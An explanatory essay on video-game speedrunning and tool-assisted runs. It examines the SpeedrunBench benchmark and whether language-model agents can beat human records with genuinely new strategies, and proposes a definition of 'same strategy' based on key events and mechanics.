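# Can language-model agents discover strategies humans have not found? The test of video-game speedrunning

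## Speedrunning, tool-assisted runs and language-model agents

A speedrun is an attempt to complete a video game, or a set part of one, in the least time under stated rules. The hobby took shape in the 1990s, when games began to track players' times and offer target times to beat. *Doom* (1993) also let players save a run as a small file containing only their inputs, which others could download and watch inside the game. Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025), in *We Call This Controller Skip*, counted more than 5.4 million runs and 2.4 million registered users on Speedrun.com, the most popular site for organising and sharing speedruns.

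Two times are comparable only if both runs follow the same rules about what counts as finishing and what is forbidden. A set of these rules is called a category. In "any%", a runner may reach the end by any means, and the end is usually the credits or the player's last moment of control. "100%" adds most of the optional objectives; in *Super Metroid* it means collecting every item. "Glitchless" forbids glitches, which are behaviours that a player can trigger but the game's designers did not intend. Other categories are specific to one game. *Super Mario 64*, for example, has separate categories for 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 stars. The players of each game negotiate the rules themselves, without a federation, and a new category tends to become official once several people want to compete in it.

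### Real-time and tool-assisted runs

In a real-time run, or RTA (for "real-time attack"), a person plays live, without slowing or rewinding the game. To make a tool-assisted run, or TAS, a person builds the run input by input in an emulator (a program that reproduces a console in software) and then replays it from start to finish.

The two most important tools are save states and frame advance, according to TASVideos, a site that publishes tool-assisted runs. A save state stores the exact condition of the game at one moment, so the author can go back and correct a mistake that lost a fraction of a second. Frame advance moves the game forward one frame, or one step of the game's clock, at a time. On a console that updates 60 times a second, a frame lasts 16.67 milliseconds. Almost all console games check the controller once per frame, according to the TASVideos glossary. Nobody can time a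 button press more finely than that, which is why runners compare runs in frames. Authors also watch the console's memory directly, for instance to read a character's exact speed.

A live run is performed in real time, while a TAS can take weeks, months or even years to make, according to Speedrun.com's introduction to the subject, *The Gold Split #18*. The author may redo pieces of it anywhere from 50 to 200,000 times. Cook and colleagues stress that people do this by hand, without AI search.

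Live and tool-assisted runs have separate leaderboards, and passing off a tool-assisted run (TAS) as live play is cheating. But live runners study tool-assisted runs closely, because a good one shows what is possible in the game. Cook and colleagues describe a TAS as a theoretical best case that a live run can match but never beat, since anyone could copy the inputs of a faster live run into a file and call that the new best TAS. This is true in principle, but in practice it depends on someone having put the work into a TAS for that game and category.

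The timing rules also differ. TASVideos rules time a run from power-on to the last input needed. Live runners of *Super Mario Bros.* start the clock when the player gains control of Mario, which makes the time for the same run about three seconds shorter.

### Why the inputs determine the run

A TAS can exist only because the game is deterministic: the same inputs from the same starting point always produce the same result. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026), in *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, a test of language-model agents on speedruns, build their formal definition of a game on this property. A game has a set of possible states S, a finite set A of inputs that the controller allows, and a fixed starting state s₀. Each input advances the game by one frame. If f stands for the rules of the game, the state after frame t is

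sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

and the list a₁, a₂, …, aₙ settles everything that happens. That list is the input trace. TASVideos compares it to the paper roll of a player piano, with button presses in place of notes.

For example, in a small invented level, the character starts at step 0 and the exit is at step 100. Holding Right moves the character one step per frame. A wall stands just past step 60, and a jump clears it only if the character takes off between 10 and 20 steps before it. Jumping does not change the forward speed. The level also has a bug. If the player presses Jump on the exact frame when the character reaches the wall, the character pops through and lands on step 80.

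| Run | Input trace | Frames | Time at 60 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First try | Right for 60 frames (hits the wall), Left for 15, Right for 55 with Jump on the first of them | 130 | 2.17 s |
| Clean jump | Right for 100 frames, with Jump on frame 45 | 100 | 1.67 s |
| Wall glitch | Right for 80 frames, with Jump on frame 60 | 80 | 1.33 s |

Anyone can replay the run from the last line of that table. It will take 80 frames every time, so nobody needs to trust its author. TASVideos checks its records the same way. It requires the input file, and a file made on a modified game will not work on an unmodified one.

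The same property makes a trace brittle. If someone edits the 80-frame run to release Right on frame 10 alone, the character falls one step behind. On frame 60 it has only reached step 59, so the Jump no longer triggers the glitch. The character takes off one step short of the wall, hits it, and pushes against it for the remaining 20 frames, so the run never finishes. Real traces are thousands of frames long, sometimes tens or hundreds of thousands.

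### How people find time

Cleaner execution alone cut the time in the invented level from 130 frames to 100. The character still jumps over the wall, but the player wastes fewer frames. Live runners improve their execution through practice, and at the top level a new personal best can take thousands of attempts. TAS authors use frame advance instead.

A route is the order of places, events and techniques by which a run reaches the goal, and choosing one is a planning problem. Sometimes the runner only has to choose an order, as in the *Dark Souls* category that requires beating every boss. Sometimes the runner also has to decide which tasks to do. In the any% run of *Final Fantasy XII*, the runner needs enough money for certain purchases and can get it by fighting monsters, doing quests or selling things. The benefit of a choice can also come late in the run. In *Hexen*, an example from the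 TASVideos guide to route planning, the Fighter is much faster through the first few levels, but a well-known live run uses the Cleric, whose weapons are better near the end. According to the guide, many of the major improvements on the site came from better routes, some of which became possible only after someone found a new glitch.

A deterministic game computes its "random" numbers by a fixed procedure. One well-known procedure, Xₙ₊₁ = (a·Xₙ + c) mod m, multiplies the last number by a constant, adds a second constant, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. If the player's inputs affect when the game draws a number, or which number comes next, the player can steer the outcome. The TASVideos page on luck manipulation gives an example of three events in a row, each with a 1 in 16 chance. On average, all three go the runner's way once in 16³ = 4,096 tries. But if the runner can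 add a short delay between the events and fix them one at a time, each takes about 16 tries, or 48 in total.

The details vary from game to game. Patashu explains in the TASVideos forum thread *How exactly does Luck Manipulation work?* that in the first two generations of *Pokémon*, the random numbers depend on how many processor cycles have passed. Handling a button press slightly changes the number of cycles, so even a press with no visible effect changes every number that follows. Timing also matters. Waiting in a *Pokémon* battle menu for an item to take effect may never work, because the game determines the result before the menu appears. Live players can do some of this without tools, and Speed Demos Archive's *Random Number Generators* describes methods that work in real time.

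Glitches open new routes. In *Celeste Classic*, spikes kill the player only when the player is moving towards them, so a runner can jump up through a row of spikes from below, touch the floor, regain the mid-air dash, and jump off again. That trick is basic compared with one TAS of *Super Mario World*, which uses pixel-perfect and frame-perfect inputs to write program code into the console's memory and then run it.

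Cook and colleagues note that people often find glitches by accident and cannot tell at first whether they are useful. Some tricks in *Super Mario Bros.* were considered "TAS-only" for years, until live runners got better or someone found an easier way to trigger them. In 2016, the glitch hunter Chris Milling (known as sockfolder) found a workable live method for one such trick by writing a program that searched Mario's possible movements by brute force. Computer search has therefore already contributed to the strategies humans have found.

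### How the community works

People do very little of this alone. TASVideos advises anyone starting a run to look first for finished runs of the game, ask on the forum and the chat server, and collect live runs, guides, maps and known bugs. Authors post unfinished runs so that others can spot mistakes and suggest techniques. By July 2007, the site's discussion of *Ocarina of Time* had reached 170 pages, and its discussion of *Super Mario 64* had reached 157.

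Each new run largely builds on earlier ones. Input files are public, and the licence on published runs lets anyone copy and build on them with credit. Under the submission rules, a run that aims for speed must match or beat all known records, including those on YouTube and Speedrun.com, and its author should use every technique known at the start of the work.

Communities also build their own tools. A modification for *Final Fantasy IX* removes the cutscenes, which cut several hours from a run, made practice bearable and drew in more runners. Players also drill single tricks from save states before trying them in a full live run.

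A find from 2026 gives a fair picture of how the pieces fit together. Somebody's game of *The Lost Levels*, a sequel to *Super Mario Bros.*, crashed. Speedrunners came across the footage and, as Kotaku reported, set about working out what had caused the crash and whether they could reproduce it in the original game. After a lot of guesswork they found a way to run code of their own choosing in *Super Mario Bros.* and skip straight to the ending, in a game that people had been picking apart for 40 years. (So far the skip is slower than simply playing well.)

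### Agents, harnesses and the question

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and write code, and many models can also read images. An LLM agent is a model that acts repeatedly in an environment through a harness, the software that sends it observations and carries out its choices. The harness includes the tools, memory, maps and instructions around the model. In a game, the harness might send the model a screenshot, receive an instruction to hold Right for ten frames, press the button, and send the next screenshot. It might instead give the model a file of inputs and a command for replaying them. A model with a map and a notebook has an easier task than the same model with only the screen, so a result depends on both the model and the harness. Fujinuma and colleagues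 ran all their models in the same harness, an open-source coding agent called Opencode.

Researchers have used games to test AI for decades, but they have rarely tested it on speedrunning. One of the most famous game-playing programs, Robin Baumgarten's Mario bot, moves much like a tool-assisted run, but it won a competition that measured distance travelled in an environment similar to *Super Mario Bros.* Programs in the competition chose an input 25 times a second, while the original game runs at about 60 frames a second, so no entrant could have performed a frame-perfect trick from the real game. Designers of game-playing programs also tend to limit the available actions to the sensible ones, whereas speedrunners rely on the others. *Resident Evil 7* speedrunners, for example, open the graphics menu several times during a run to change the frame-rate cap. Cook and colleagues knew of no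 game-playing AI that had been given access to the settings menu.

Benchmarks for LLM agents have mostly measured how far an agent gets or whether it reaches the end. This is informative while agents fail, but those that finish all get the same score, and they have only done what many ordinary players did before them. Speedrunning sets a much higher bar, which is the best time people have achieved after years of shared work. An agent that beats that time under the same rules has done something that no recorded human run has. Can agents do this, and when they do, is the gain from a new strategy or a tidier version of an old one?

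SpeedrunBench, which Fujinuma and colleagues at Patronus AI, the University of Washington and the Institute of Science Tokyo published in October 2026, scores agents by speed in nine games. (An earlier contest, the PokéAgent Challenge of 2025, had a speedrunning track, but only for *Pokémon*.) It has three settings. In live play (ONLINE), the agent sees the current screen and chooses the next input or short series of inputs. In from-scratch editing (OFFLINE-SCRATCH), it writes and revises a whole input trace without an example. In seeded editing (OFFLINE-SEED), it starts from a trace that already reaches the goal and tries to shorten it. In both editing settings, the agent submits one trace per turn, normally for 200 turns, and after each turn it learns how many frames the trace took to reach the goal or, if it failed, how far it got. Three of the games, *SuperTux*, *Tuxemon* and *SuperTuxKart*,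 are open-source counterparts of famous titles, and their routes and records are much less likely to appear in a model's training data. The benchmark compares agents with world records that people set in real time, so a TAS of the same game may well be faster than the record.

| Game | Genre | Task |
|---|---|---|
| *Super Mario Bros.* | Platformer | Finish level 1-1 |
| *Super Mario Land* | Platformer | Finish level 1-1 |
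| *SuperTux* | Platformer | Finish the level "Welcome to Antarctica" |
| *Pokémon Blue/Red* | Role-playing | Win the first gym badge |
| *Tuxemon* | Role-playing | Reach the first gym |
| *Mario Kart 64* | Racing | Fastest time on Wario Stadium |
| *SuperTuxKart* | Racing | Fastest time on Black Forest |
| *Astray* | Maze puzzle | Finish level 1 |
| *Civilization I* | Strategy | Reach turn 10 |

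## The best known run and the best possible run

Every category of a game has three best times: the real-time record, the tool-assisted record and the true minimum. The true minimum is the length of the shortest input trace that reaches the goal under the rules, whether or not anyone has found it.

Anyone can look up the records, but the minimum is usually unknown. A finished run of 10,000 frames proves that the minimum is 10,000 or less, and leaves open how much less. Both records are therefore only upper bounds on the minimum. If all the times follow the same rules, and someone has put real work into the TAS, they stand in this order:

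true minimum ≤ tool-assisted record ≤ real-time record

Even in *Super Mario Bros.*, live and tool-assisted runs do not always follow the same rules. Pressing left and right at the same time makes Mario move faster, as Kotaku Australia explains. The rules allow this in a TAS but ban it in live runs, so the any% category has two tool-assisted records. *Submission #2964* (HappyLee, 2010) presents a run of 17,868 frames that uses the trick. The clock for live runs starts 197 frames later, according to Speed Demos Archive's *Super Mario Bros./Any% Strategy*, so by that clock the run takes 17,671 frames, or 4:54.03. The best TAS without the trick takes 4:54.265, which is 14 frames longer, and this is the time that live runners are trying to reach.

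### The argument that speedrunning resists saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the systems taking it score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Fujinuma and colleagues grant that no finite benchmark is immune to this, but they expect speedrunning to hold out longer than most. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A deterministic game has a finite number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the machine's memory, and the number of possible runs grows with every frame.
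2. Finding out whether a player can complete *Super Mario Bros.* at all is already NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case without the work exploding as the cases get bigger.
3. Finding the fastest run is harder still, because the run must be optimal as well as successful.
4. To prove that a run is the fastest, someone needs either a lower bound (a proof that every run contains at least so many unavoidable frames) or a search through everything the player can reach.
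5. A new record therefore shows that a game was not saturated, but nobody can show that a game *is* saturated without solving the whole optimisation problem.

They conclude that "there is almost always a faster completion time waiting to be discovered".

A lower bound on a run's time can be wrong if its proof overlooks a way to move. In the invented level from the introduction, the exit is 100 steps away and the character walks one step per frame. If walking were the only way to move, no run could take fewer than 100 frames, but the wall glitch lets a player finish in 80.

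But it doesn't follow from these steps that a faster run probably exists. They establish only that people will rarely *know* that a run is the fastest. A record can equal the true minimum for decades without anyone being able to prove it.

### What the hardness result covers

Aloupis, Demaine and colleagues (2012) proved the NP-hardness result in *Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard*. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied, where each clause is short, such as "x or not-y or z".

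They then show how to turn any such formula into a Mario level. For each variable, Mario must choose between two paths, which stand for "true" and "false", and he cannot go back to take the other. Along each path, he unlocks the clauses that his choice satisfies. A final corridor runs through every clause, and he can get through it only if he has unlocked them all. Mario can therefore reach the goal if and only if the formula has a solution, so a fast general method for deciding whether Mario levels can be completed would also be a fast method for 3-SAT.

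More variables need a bigger level, so the result concerns a generalised game in which levels can be any size. The cartridge that people speedrun contains a fixed set of levels, and the result does not establish how hard any one of them is. MIT News made the same point about a later paper that placed the generalised game in a harder class, PSPACE. That paper showed that someone could build such hard levels from Mario's existing elements, but did not try to show that Nintendo had ever released one.

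The generalisation also has to enlarge the screen. In the real game, things well off screen reset to their starting state. Aloupis and colleagues point out that if levels can grow but the screen cannot, the number of possible states grows only polynomially with the size of the level, and a program can go through all of them. If the program visits the states in order of how many frames they take to reach, it also finds the fastest run. Demaine, Viglietta and Williams confirmed the polynomial result for levels stored piece by piece in *Super Mario Bros. is Harder/Easier Than We Thought* (2016). If the level data can use shorthand for long repeated stretches, the problem becomes hard again, though in a weaker sense. A polynomial number of states can still be far too many for a real computer to search, but this is a different obstacle from the one in the argument.

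Another problem for a speedrunning benchmark is that Aloupis and colleagues assumed a game without major glitches, which they considered flaws in the implementation and not part of the game. As an example of what they excluded, they gave a speedrun of *Super Mario World* that uses a glitch to end the game in under three minutes. Demaine and colleagues later proved hardness even with the known glitches of *Super Mario Bros.*, but their proofs also concern generalised levels.

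### A minimum exists, and short levels may be close to it

Any fixed, deterministic game that someone has finished has a fastest possible run, so its record cannot keep falling forever. Frame counts are whole numbers, and if one trace reaches the goal in n frames, only finitely many traces are shorter. One successful trace must therefore be at least as short as all the others.

Checking every trace is infeasible. The NES controller has eight buttons, so each frame allows 256 combinations, and 1,000 frames (less than 17 seconds of play) allow about 10^2,408 traces. But most of these traces differ in ways that don't matter, so a good search can ignore many of them.

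One author on TASVideos extracted the code for Mario's movement from the game, dropped the enemies, and searched every possible movement through short, precise sections such as a clip into a wall. Each state took up only about ten bytes, but a home computer still ran out of memory at around a billion states, so the author could not search whole levels. In most of the sections, the best possible movement was the same as in the existing TAS or barely faster. The author saved 45 frames in the category that forbids warps but found none to save in any%.

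This is not a proof, because the model left out the enemies and covered only one small stretch at a time. The author reasonably concluded that pure optimisation could not improve the any% run any further, but that a new strategy still might.

The same author's notes on level 1-1 raise a problem for SpeedrunBench, which uses that level as its *Super Mario Bros.* task. After most levels, the game starts the next one only when an internal timer ticks, once every 21 frames, so a player who finishes slightly faster usually waits longer for the tick. The last level, 8-4, is the only one where every frame saved shortens the run. In 1-1, the best known run misses an earlier tick by one frame. Saving that frame would save 21 in the full game, so TAS authors have had a strong reason to look for it. The notes' author saw no hope of saving it.

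The benchmark counts frames within the level, so it would reward a one-frame gain, but there may be none to find. If several agents matched the best known time for 1-1, they would all get the same score, and the task would be saturated for practical purposes, whether or not anyone could prove that no faster run exists. A long role-playing game leaves much more room for improvement because the runner has more decisions to make and more luck to manipulate. The argument that the benchmark will resist saturation is therefore much stronger for some of the nine games than for others.

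### How perfect is a perfect run?

The full any% run of *Super Mario Bros.* is probably the best place to see both sides of this. Live runners have closed almost the entire gap to the 4:54.265 TAS:

| Date | Runner | Time | Frames above 4:54.265 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Kosmic | 4:55.913 | 99 |
| April 2021 | Niftski | 4:54.948 | 41 |
| August 2025 | averge11 | 4:54.415 | 9 |
| June 2026 | LeKukie | 4:54.365 | 6 |
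| August 2026 | Niftski | 4:54.332 | 4 |
| October 2026 | Niftski | 4:54.299 | 2 |

The target barely moved in that time. It was already 4:54.265 when Niftski became the first person to break 4:55 (*The 4:55 barrier broken in Super Mario Bros*, 2021). By June 2026, Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of Super Mario Bros. (Any%)* counted six frames left before humans could play the game as well as a robot. Velasco (2026), in *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy*, described Niftski's October record as two frames short of a theoretically perfect run.

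"Perfect" here means equal to the best TAS that follows the live rules. Such a run combines all the known techniques with flawless inputs, as WinFuture's *Neuer Weltrekord* (2026) explains, but it cannot include techniques that nobody knows about. The standard has also changed before. Speed Demos Archive still lists an older TAS by HappyLee at 4:54.28, roughly one frame slower than today's target, and Kotaku Australia reported that another author, Maru370, had set a new record under the live rules.

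The TAS record for runs that allow pressing left and right together has a similar history. HappyLee's 2010 run beat, by one frame, a run that the submission calls among "the most unbeatable movies on our site". HappyLee saved the frame by thinking of a better way to slow down in a scene with fish in 8-4. Twelve years later, the run in *Submission #7463* (Thegame22, 2022) only matched the time as measured by the live clock.

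In April 2026, when the run already looked finished, Polygon and Kotaku reported a glitch that lets players run their own code in *Super Mario Bros.* One of the people who found it, threecreepio, began looking in early 2025, confident that it was impossible. The plan was to overload the game with enemies in a glitched underwater area so that it would write data in the wrong place. After months of dead ends, the method still needed one more enemy in the right spot, and the only one available was a Goomba that walked the wrong way. Then threecreepio realised that Goombas turn into Buzzy Beetles once the player has beaten the game, and that a Buzzy Beetle turns to face the player when it lands. Getting usable code took several more discoveries, including one that works only if the player is Luigi.

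This glitch has not changed the any% record. It works only on the Famicom Disk System version, because a cartridge's program is much harder to overwrite, according to HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years*. Even there, the run is slower than the ordinary TAS, so it is not evidence that 4:54.265 can be beaten. But it shows that experts had missed a major glitch for 40 years, even though their work included an exhaustive search of Mario's movement.

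In the sequel, a closely related glitch did save time. *The Lost Levels* already had a highly optimised run of under eight minutes when the original crash, in March 2025, led to a skip that saves 17 seconds in the final level, according to *Mario's Next ACE*, an issue of Speedrun.com's newsletter. That is more than 1,000 frames, in a game where people had been competing to save single frames. HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues (2026), in *Submission #10211*, then cut another nine frames from the new route through ordinary refinement.

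As players refine a known route, their gains shrink from 50 frames to three to one, which shows that little improvement is left. Shrinking gains don't show whether new techniques remain to be found. A record that has stood for 15 years is therefore good evidence that nobody can improve the known route much further, but rather weak evidence that there is no other route. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many people have been looking. In a less popular category of *Super Mario Bros.*, which forbids the B button, TASVideos (2026) published a run in February that beat the previous one by 43 frames, thanks to a few new strategies.

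### Edited runs and live records

In SpeedrunBench's editing settings, agents work the way a person does when making a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), but the benchmark compares their results with live records. This comparison favours the agent, because its inputs land on exactly the frames it chose, while a live player has to press the buttons at full speed and can't undo mistakes.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that copied HappyLee's file from 2010 would beat the October 2026 live record by 16 frames, and one that copied the best TAS that follows the live rules would beat it by two. Neither agent would have found anything new. The advantage from copying is probably larger in games that depend on luck, because an editor can manipulate luck far more freely than a live player can.

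Some of the records are also easier to beat than they seem, because they are taken from longer runs. The *Super Mario Land* figure is the level 1-1 portion of a run through the whole game. The *Pokémon* figure, about 40,435 frames to the first badge, comes from a complete glitchless run of 1 hour 43 minutes. That player was trying to finish the game quickly, and might well have spent time early on something that saved time several badges later. An agent that only has to reach the first badge can skip this, so beating that split would not show that it is faster than the best human at the same task.

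Both biases make the record easier for an agent to beat, so they do not weaken a finding that agents fall short. No agent reached a record in SpeedrunBench's main experiments, and a stricter baseline, such as a faster tool-assisted run, would have put them further behind. The choice of baseline matters once an agent beats the live record. If its time falls between the live and tool-assisted records, it has played more precisely than people can play live, but people may already have known every technique it used. Only a time below both records is faster than any run people are known to have made.

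A neglected tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) can be slower than the best live run, so the fair baseline is whichever is faster, after adjusting for differences in timing and rules.

The TAS also has to be current. In one experiment, Fujinuma and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol what they call a near-optimal TAS of *Super Mario Bros.*, and the model returned a trace three frames faster. But the TAS they started from dates from 2003 and takes 18,834 frames. HappyLee's TAS, public since 2010, takes 17,868, so the improved version was still about 16 seconds slower.

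## What counts as a new strategy

A run's frame count doesn't show whether its strategy is new. The run that ends *Super Mario Bros.* by executing the player's own code used a new strategy but is slower than the ordinary record. Its creators knew this, and wrote on TASVideos that their main goal was to achieve the impossible. Far more often, a runner beats a record by a few frames with tricks that everybody already knows.

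### Fewer frames, same play

Some gains don't involve better play. JayKondeck's first full TAS of the game, *Submission #8588* (JayKondeck, 2023), became 386 frames shorter when the judge trimmed the blank inputs. In *Submission #435* (Bisqwit, 2004), Bisqwit removed a 72-frame wait at the startup screen from a run by Mana, who had believed only the time after pressing Start mattered.

The choice of stopping point can reverse a ranking. *Submission #740* (pom, 2005) compares two earlier runs, one by pom and one by Phil. Pom's run is one frame faster than Phil's if timing stops when the player lets go of all the buttons, on frame 17,978, but three frames slower if it stops when Mario touches the axe that ends the game, on frame 18,000.

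TASVideos deals with this by counting only gains in gameplay. If switching to a different version of the game makes a run 600 frames shorter, its author has to save more than 600 frames for it to count as an improvement. A run on a slower version can count as an improvement even if it is longer. The rules also say that an author who finds a trick worth 30 seconds should submit a run at least 30 seconds faster, apart from unavoidable losses, so that the trick doesn't make up for sloppy play elsewhere.

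None of these rules requires a new idea. Authors may copy each other's time-saving strategies without giving credit, which the site regards as unavoidable. They must give credit only if they copy someone's artistic choices or work directly from that person's input file. The community has no rule for deciding whether a strategy is new, though its strict standard for what counts as faster is a good one to borrow.

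### Six kinds of improvement

Real gains in play come in roughly six kinds, which differ in how much somebody had to find out.

The simplest kind of improvement is **cleaner execution**, in which the runner follows the same plan but wastes fewer frames. LeKukie's live record of June 2026 beat the previous one by three frames, according to Guinness World Records. Both runners were trying to match the same tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), and at this level runners improve mostly by hitting known inputs more precisely.

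**Local optimisation** changes the plan over a short stretch and leaves the rest alone. TASVideos's breakdown of the 45-frame improvement by the author who searched Mario's movement by computer includes two examples. A tighter wall clip in level 4-4 saved 21 frames by reaching an earlier tick of the timer that starts the next level. Avoiding lag in 6-4 saved another three (on a lag frame, the console hasn't finished its work in time and the game stands still). The remaining 21 came from a better route for collecting power-ups in World 1, which is a different kind of improvement, so it makes more sense to classify each gain than a whole run.

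Authors can also **recombine known segments**. For *Submission #471* (pom, 2004), a record at the time, pom made 80% of the run by editing a file. TASVideos' *User Files for Super Mario Bros*, where people post unfinished and unofficial work, includes a 2023 run that slightly improved on an existing one. NotThinkAnything played level 8-2 and a small part of 8-4, and DJ Incendration made the rest.

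The fourth kind is **making a known idea work**. Players already knew a glitch in which Mario gets stuck on the flagpole at the end of a level. In *Submission #1891*, klmz (2008) used it in 8-2 and saved 21 frames. The glitch would have saved 126 frames if it had needed no set-up, and the hard part was making the set-up short enough to save any time. Other known ideas have not yet been made to work. In the notes to the 2010 record, HappyLee describes a faster way through the bricks in 4-2 that saves nothing because it falls two frames short of the next tick.

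Another kind of new strategy is a **new technique or glitch**. The TASVideos entry for one run of a game closely related to *Super Mario Bros.* lists a "Fake Vine". Pressing left and right together at a precise moment makes the game treat the middle of the level as if it contained a vine, and Mario shoots up and to the right. In *User File #639044331785938472*, HappyLee (2026) reports a complicated way of kicking Koopa shells in a two-player modification of the original game that lets the players skip entering the castle at the end of three levels. That run beat the previous record by 337 frames, mainly because of the new trick.

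Finally, a runner can find a **new route**. According to TASVideos, Lord Tom and Mitjitsu improved the *Super Mario Bros. 3* record by 96 frames in May 2009 with a run that took a completely new path through Bowser's castle.

The number of frames saved doesn't reliably show whether a strategy is new. Trimming JayKondeck's file cut four times as many frames as the run with the new path through Bowser's castle did. HappyLee's 2010 record was only one frame faster than the run before it, but it came from a new idea about how to slow Mario down.

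### New to the maker and new to everyone

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes two kinds of creative idea. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the mind that produced it, even if other people have had it before. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody is known to have had it before. H-creative ideas are a minority of P-creative ideas.

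Boden thought P-creativity was the more important of the two for explaining how minds work. Whether someone else had an idea first is a historical fact that doesn't change how the second person arrived at it.

It matters both whether a strategy is new to humans and whether it is new to the agent. An agent that had never come across the flagpole glitch and worked it out by experimenting would have found nothing that humans had missed, but it would still have shown the ability that a real discovery needs. An agent that beat every record by combining tricks from its training data might have shown much less of that ability, even though its time was new. It is hard to tell whether a trick is new to a language model, because the model may have read about it, so this needs separate tests for memorised routes.

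Historical novelty is easier to check in speedrunning than in most fields, because input files are public and dated. But the record is incomplete. People can look up HappyLee's failed idea for 4-2 only because HappyLee mentioned it in the submission notes. Many other ideas were probably only discussed in private.

It can also be hard to say who made a discovery. At least four people contributed to the 17-second skip in *The Lost Levels*, according to TASVideos. LuigiSidekick crashed the game by accident and posted the crash on Twitter. Simplistic6502 confirmed that it might let players run their own code, threecreepio worked out how to deliver that code, and web2000 made the first full TAS. An agent could have done any one of these jobs without doing the others, so "an AI discovered the skip" would mean something rather different if the agent had caused the accidental crash than if it had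 done the work that followed.

### Why comparing traces fails

A convenient way to measure novelty would be to automatically compare the agent's input trace with every known trace and call it new if it is different enough. The simplest measure of difference is the number of frames on which two traces have different inputs. A better one is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one trace into the other.

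If a runner waits one extra frame near the start, a frame-by-frame count compares every later input with one that is off by a frame, so two nearly identical runs can look very different. Edit distance avoids this by counting the extra frame as a single insertion.

But it can't fix what happens when the delay changes the random numbers. OmerAras55 had this problem in a category that allows as few button presses as possible. Saving 11 frames in the first room of 8-4 changed the pattern of Bowser's fire, which cost one frame in the water room. A bad hammer pattern then cost another frame in the last room, for a net gain of nine. The strategy stayed the same, but the player had to adjust the later inputs. The effect can be much larger in *Pokémon*, where a one-frame delay can lead to a different wild encounter, or none, and every input after that may have to change.

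Two traces can therefore differ greatly without using different strategies, and a new strategy may change only a few inputs. In the invented level from the introduction, the clean jump and the wall glitch have the same inputs on 78 of their first 80 frames. They differ only on frame 45, where one run jumps over the wall, and on frame 60, where the other jumps through it. By edit distance, the two runs are closer than many trivial variations on the clean jump would be to each other. In a trace of 18,000 frames, a new glitch that changes only ten of them could easily be missed.

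Finishing times don't help identify new strategies either. *Submission #7110* (SMBistic, 2021) takes 17,868 frames, the same as HappyLee's 2010 run, and uses tricks that were already familiar. RAT926, trying to crash *Super Mario Bros.* as quickly as possible, also tied an earlier time, but used a completely different method and posted the file for that reason.

### A definition of "same strategy"

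Comparing what happens in the game works better than comparing button presses. A key event is a change that the rest of the run depends on, such as taking a warp, picking up a power-up or beating a boss. A mechanic is a game behavior, intended or not, that the player uses to cause a key event. Running and the flagpole glitch are both mechanics.

A run can then be written as a list

(e₁, M₁), (e₂, M₂), …, (eₖ, Mₖ)

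where eᵢ is the i-th key event and Mᵢ is the set of mechanics the player used to get there from the event before. Two runs follow the same strategy if their lists are identical: the same key events in the same order, with the same mechanics. A strategy is new if its list matches none of the earlier ones. Boden's distinction comes down to which earlier runs are in the comparison. They can be all the runs the maker knows about, or all the runs anybody has made.

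In the invented level, the clumsy first try and the clean jump share a strategy, although one takes 30 frames longer. The wall glitch is a different one, because it gets past the wall with a different mechanic. Real cases are less tidy:

| Case | Key events | Mechanics | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmerAras55 saves 11 frames in 8-4 and loses two to enemy patterns | Same | Same | Same strategy |
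| HappyLee finds a better way to slow down among the fish in 8-4 | Same | Probably the same | Same strategy, better optimised |
| HappyLee goes through the lower bricks in 4-2 instead of the upper ones | Same | Arguably different | Arguably a new strategy, but no faster |
| klmz uses the flagpole glitch in 8-2 | Same | One more, already known | New strategy made of known parts |
| Players run their own code in *The Lost Levels* | Different ending | New | New strategy with a new part |

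Luck manipulation is another awkward case. *Submission #476* (Phil and Genisto, 2004) beat the record by three frames and left many of the enemies in 8-2 alive to control the game's randomness. Controlling randomness is a mechanic, but the resulting pattern of enemies shouldn't count as one, or every run that got lucky in a different way would have its own strategy.

The weak point of the definition, as the rows about HappyLee show, is that somebody has to decide how finely to divide the mechanics. If "going through the bricks" is one mechanic, the detour in 4-2 doesn't change which mechanics the run uses. HappyLee chose it purely for entertainment, because the faster path would still have missed the next tick. But players treat these moves as separate. For example, flamexx reports replacing the "mana clip" in 4-2 with the "top clip", and says this doesn't save any time. Depending on how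 finely the mechanics are divided, every run could count as new, or none could. The list of mechanics should therefore be fixed before anyone looks at the agent's run.

One reasonable check is to give the list to an expert who knows every mechanic on it but has never seen the run. If the expert can reproduce the run with about the same finishing time, the list has probably captured everything that matters. If not, the run contains something the list left out. HappyLee's way of slowing down might well fail this check, because people who knew all the standard tricks considered the run it beat nearly unbeatable. In a run this heavily optimised, even a local optimisation can be a real discovery.

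A program could read many of the key events from the game's memory, which TAS authors already watch. Recognising a new mechanic is harder and will usually take a person who knows the game. The *Pokémon Blue* run reported in December 2026 needs the same work, because a faster time alone doesn't show what was new.

### The three-frame and 26-frame results

GPT-5.6-sol had 200 turns to improve Bisqwit's 18,834-frame TAS from 2003, and it saved three frames. In a second experiment, Fujinuma and colleagues merged two other traces of *Super Mario Bros.* into one that was 26 frames faster than the better of the two.

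People soon beat Bisqwit's run. By November 2004, Mana had cut the time to 18,076 frames, and by the end of that year Phil and Genisto were below 18,000. TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario Bros* still listed HappyLee's run as current in early 2026. GPT-5.6-sol started from a trace roughly 966 frames slower than HappyLee's run and recovered three of those frames.

Saving three frames may not have improved on Bisqwit's own work. The paper cites the 2003 run at 5:15.65, but TASVideos also lists early versions by Bisqwit at 5:15.60, which is three frames shorter, and at 5:13.05.

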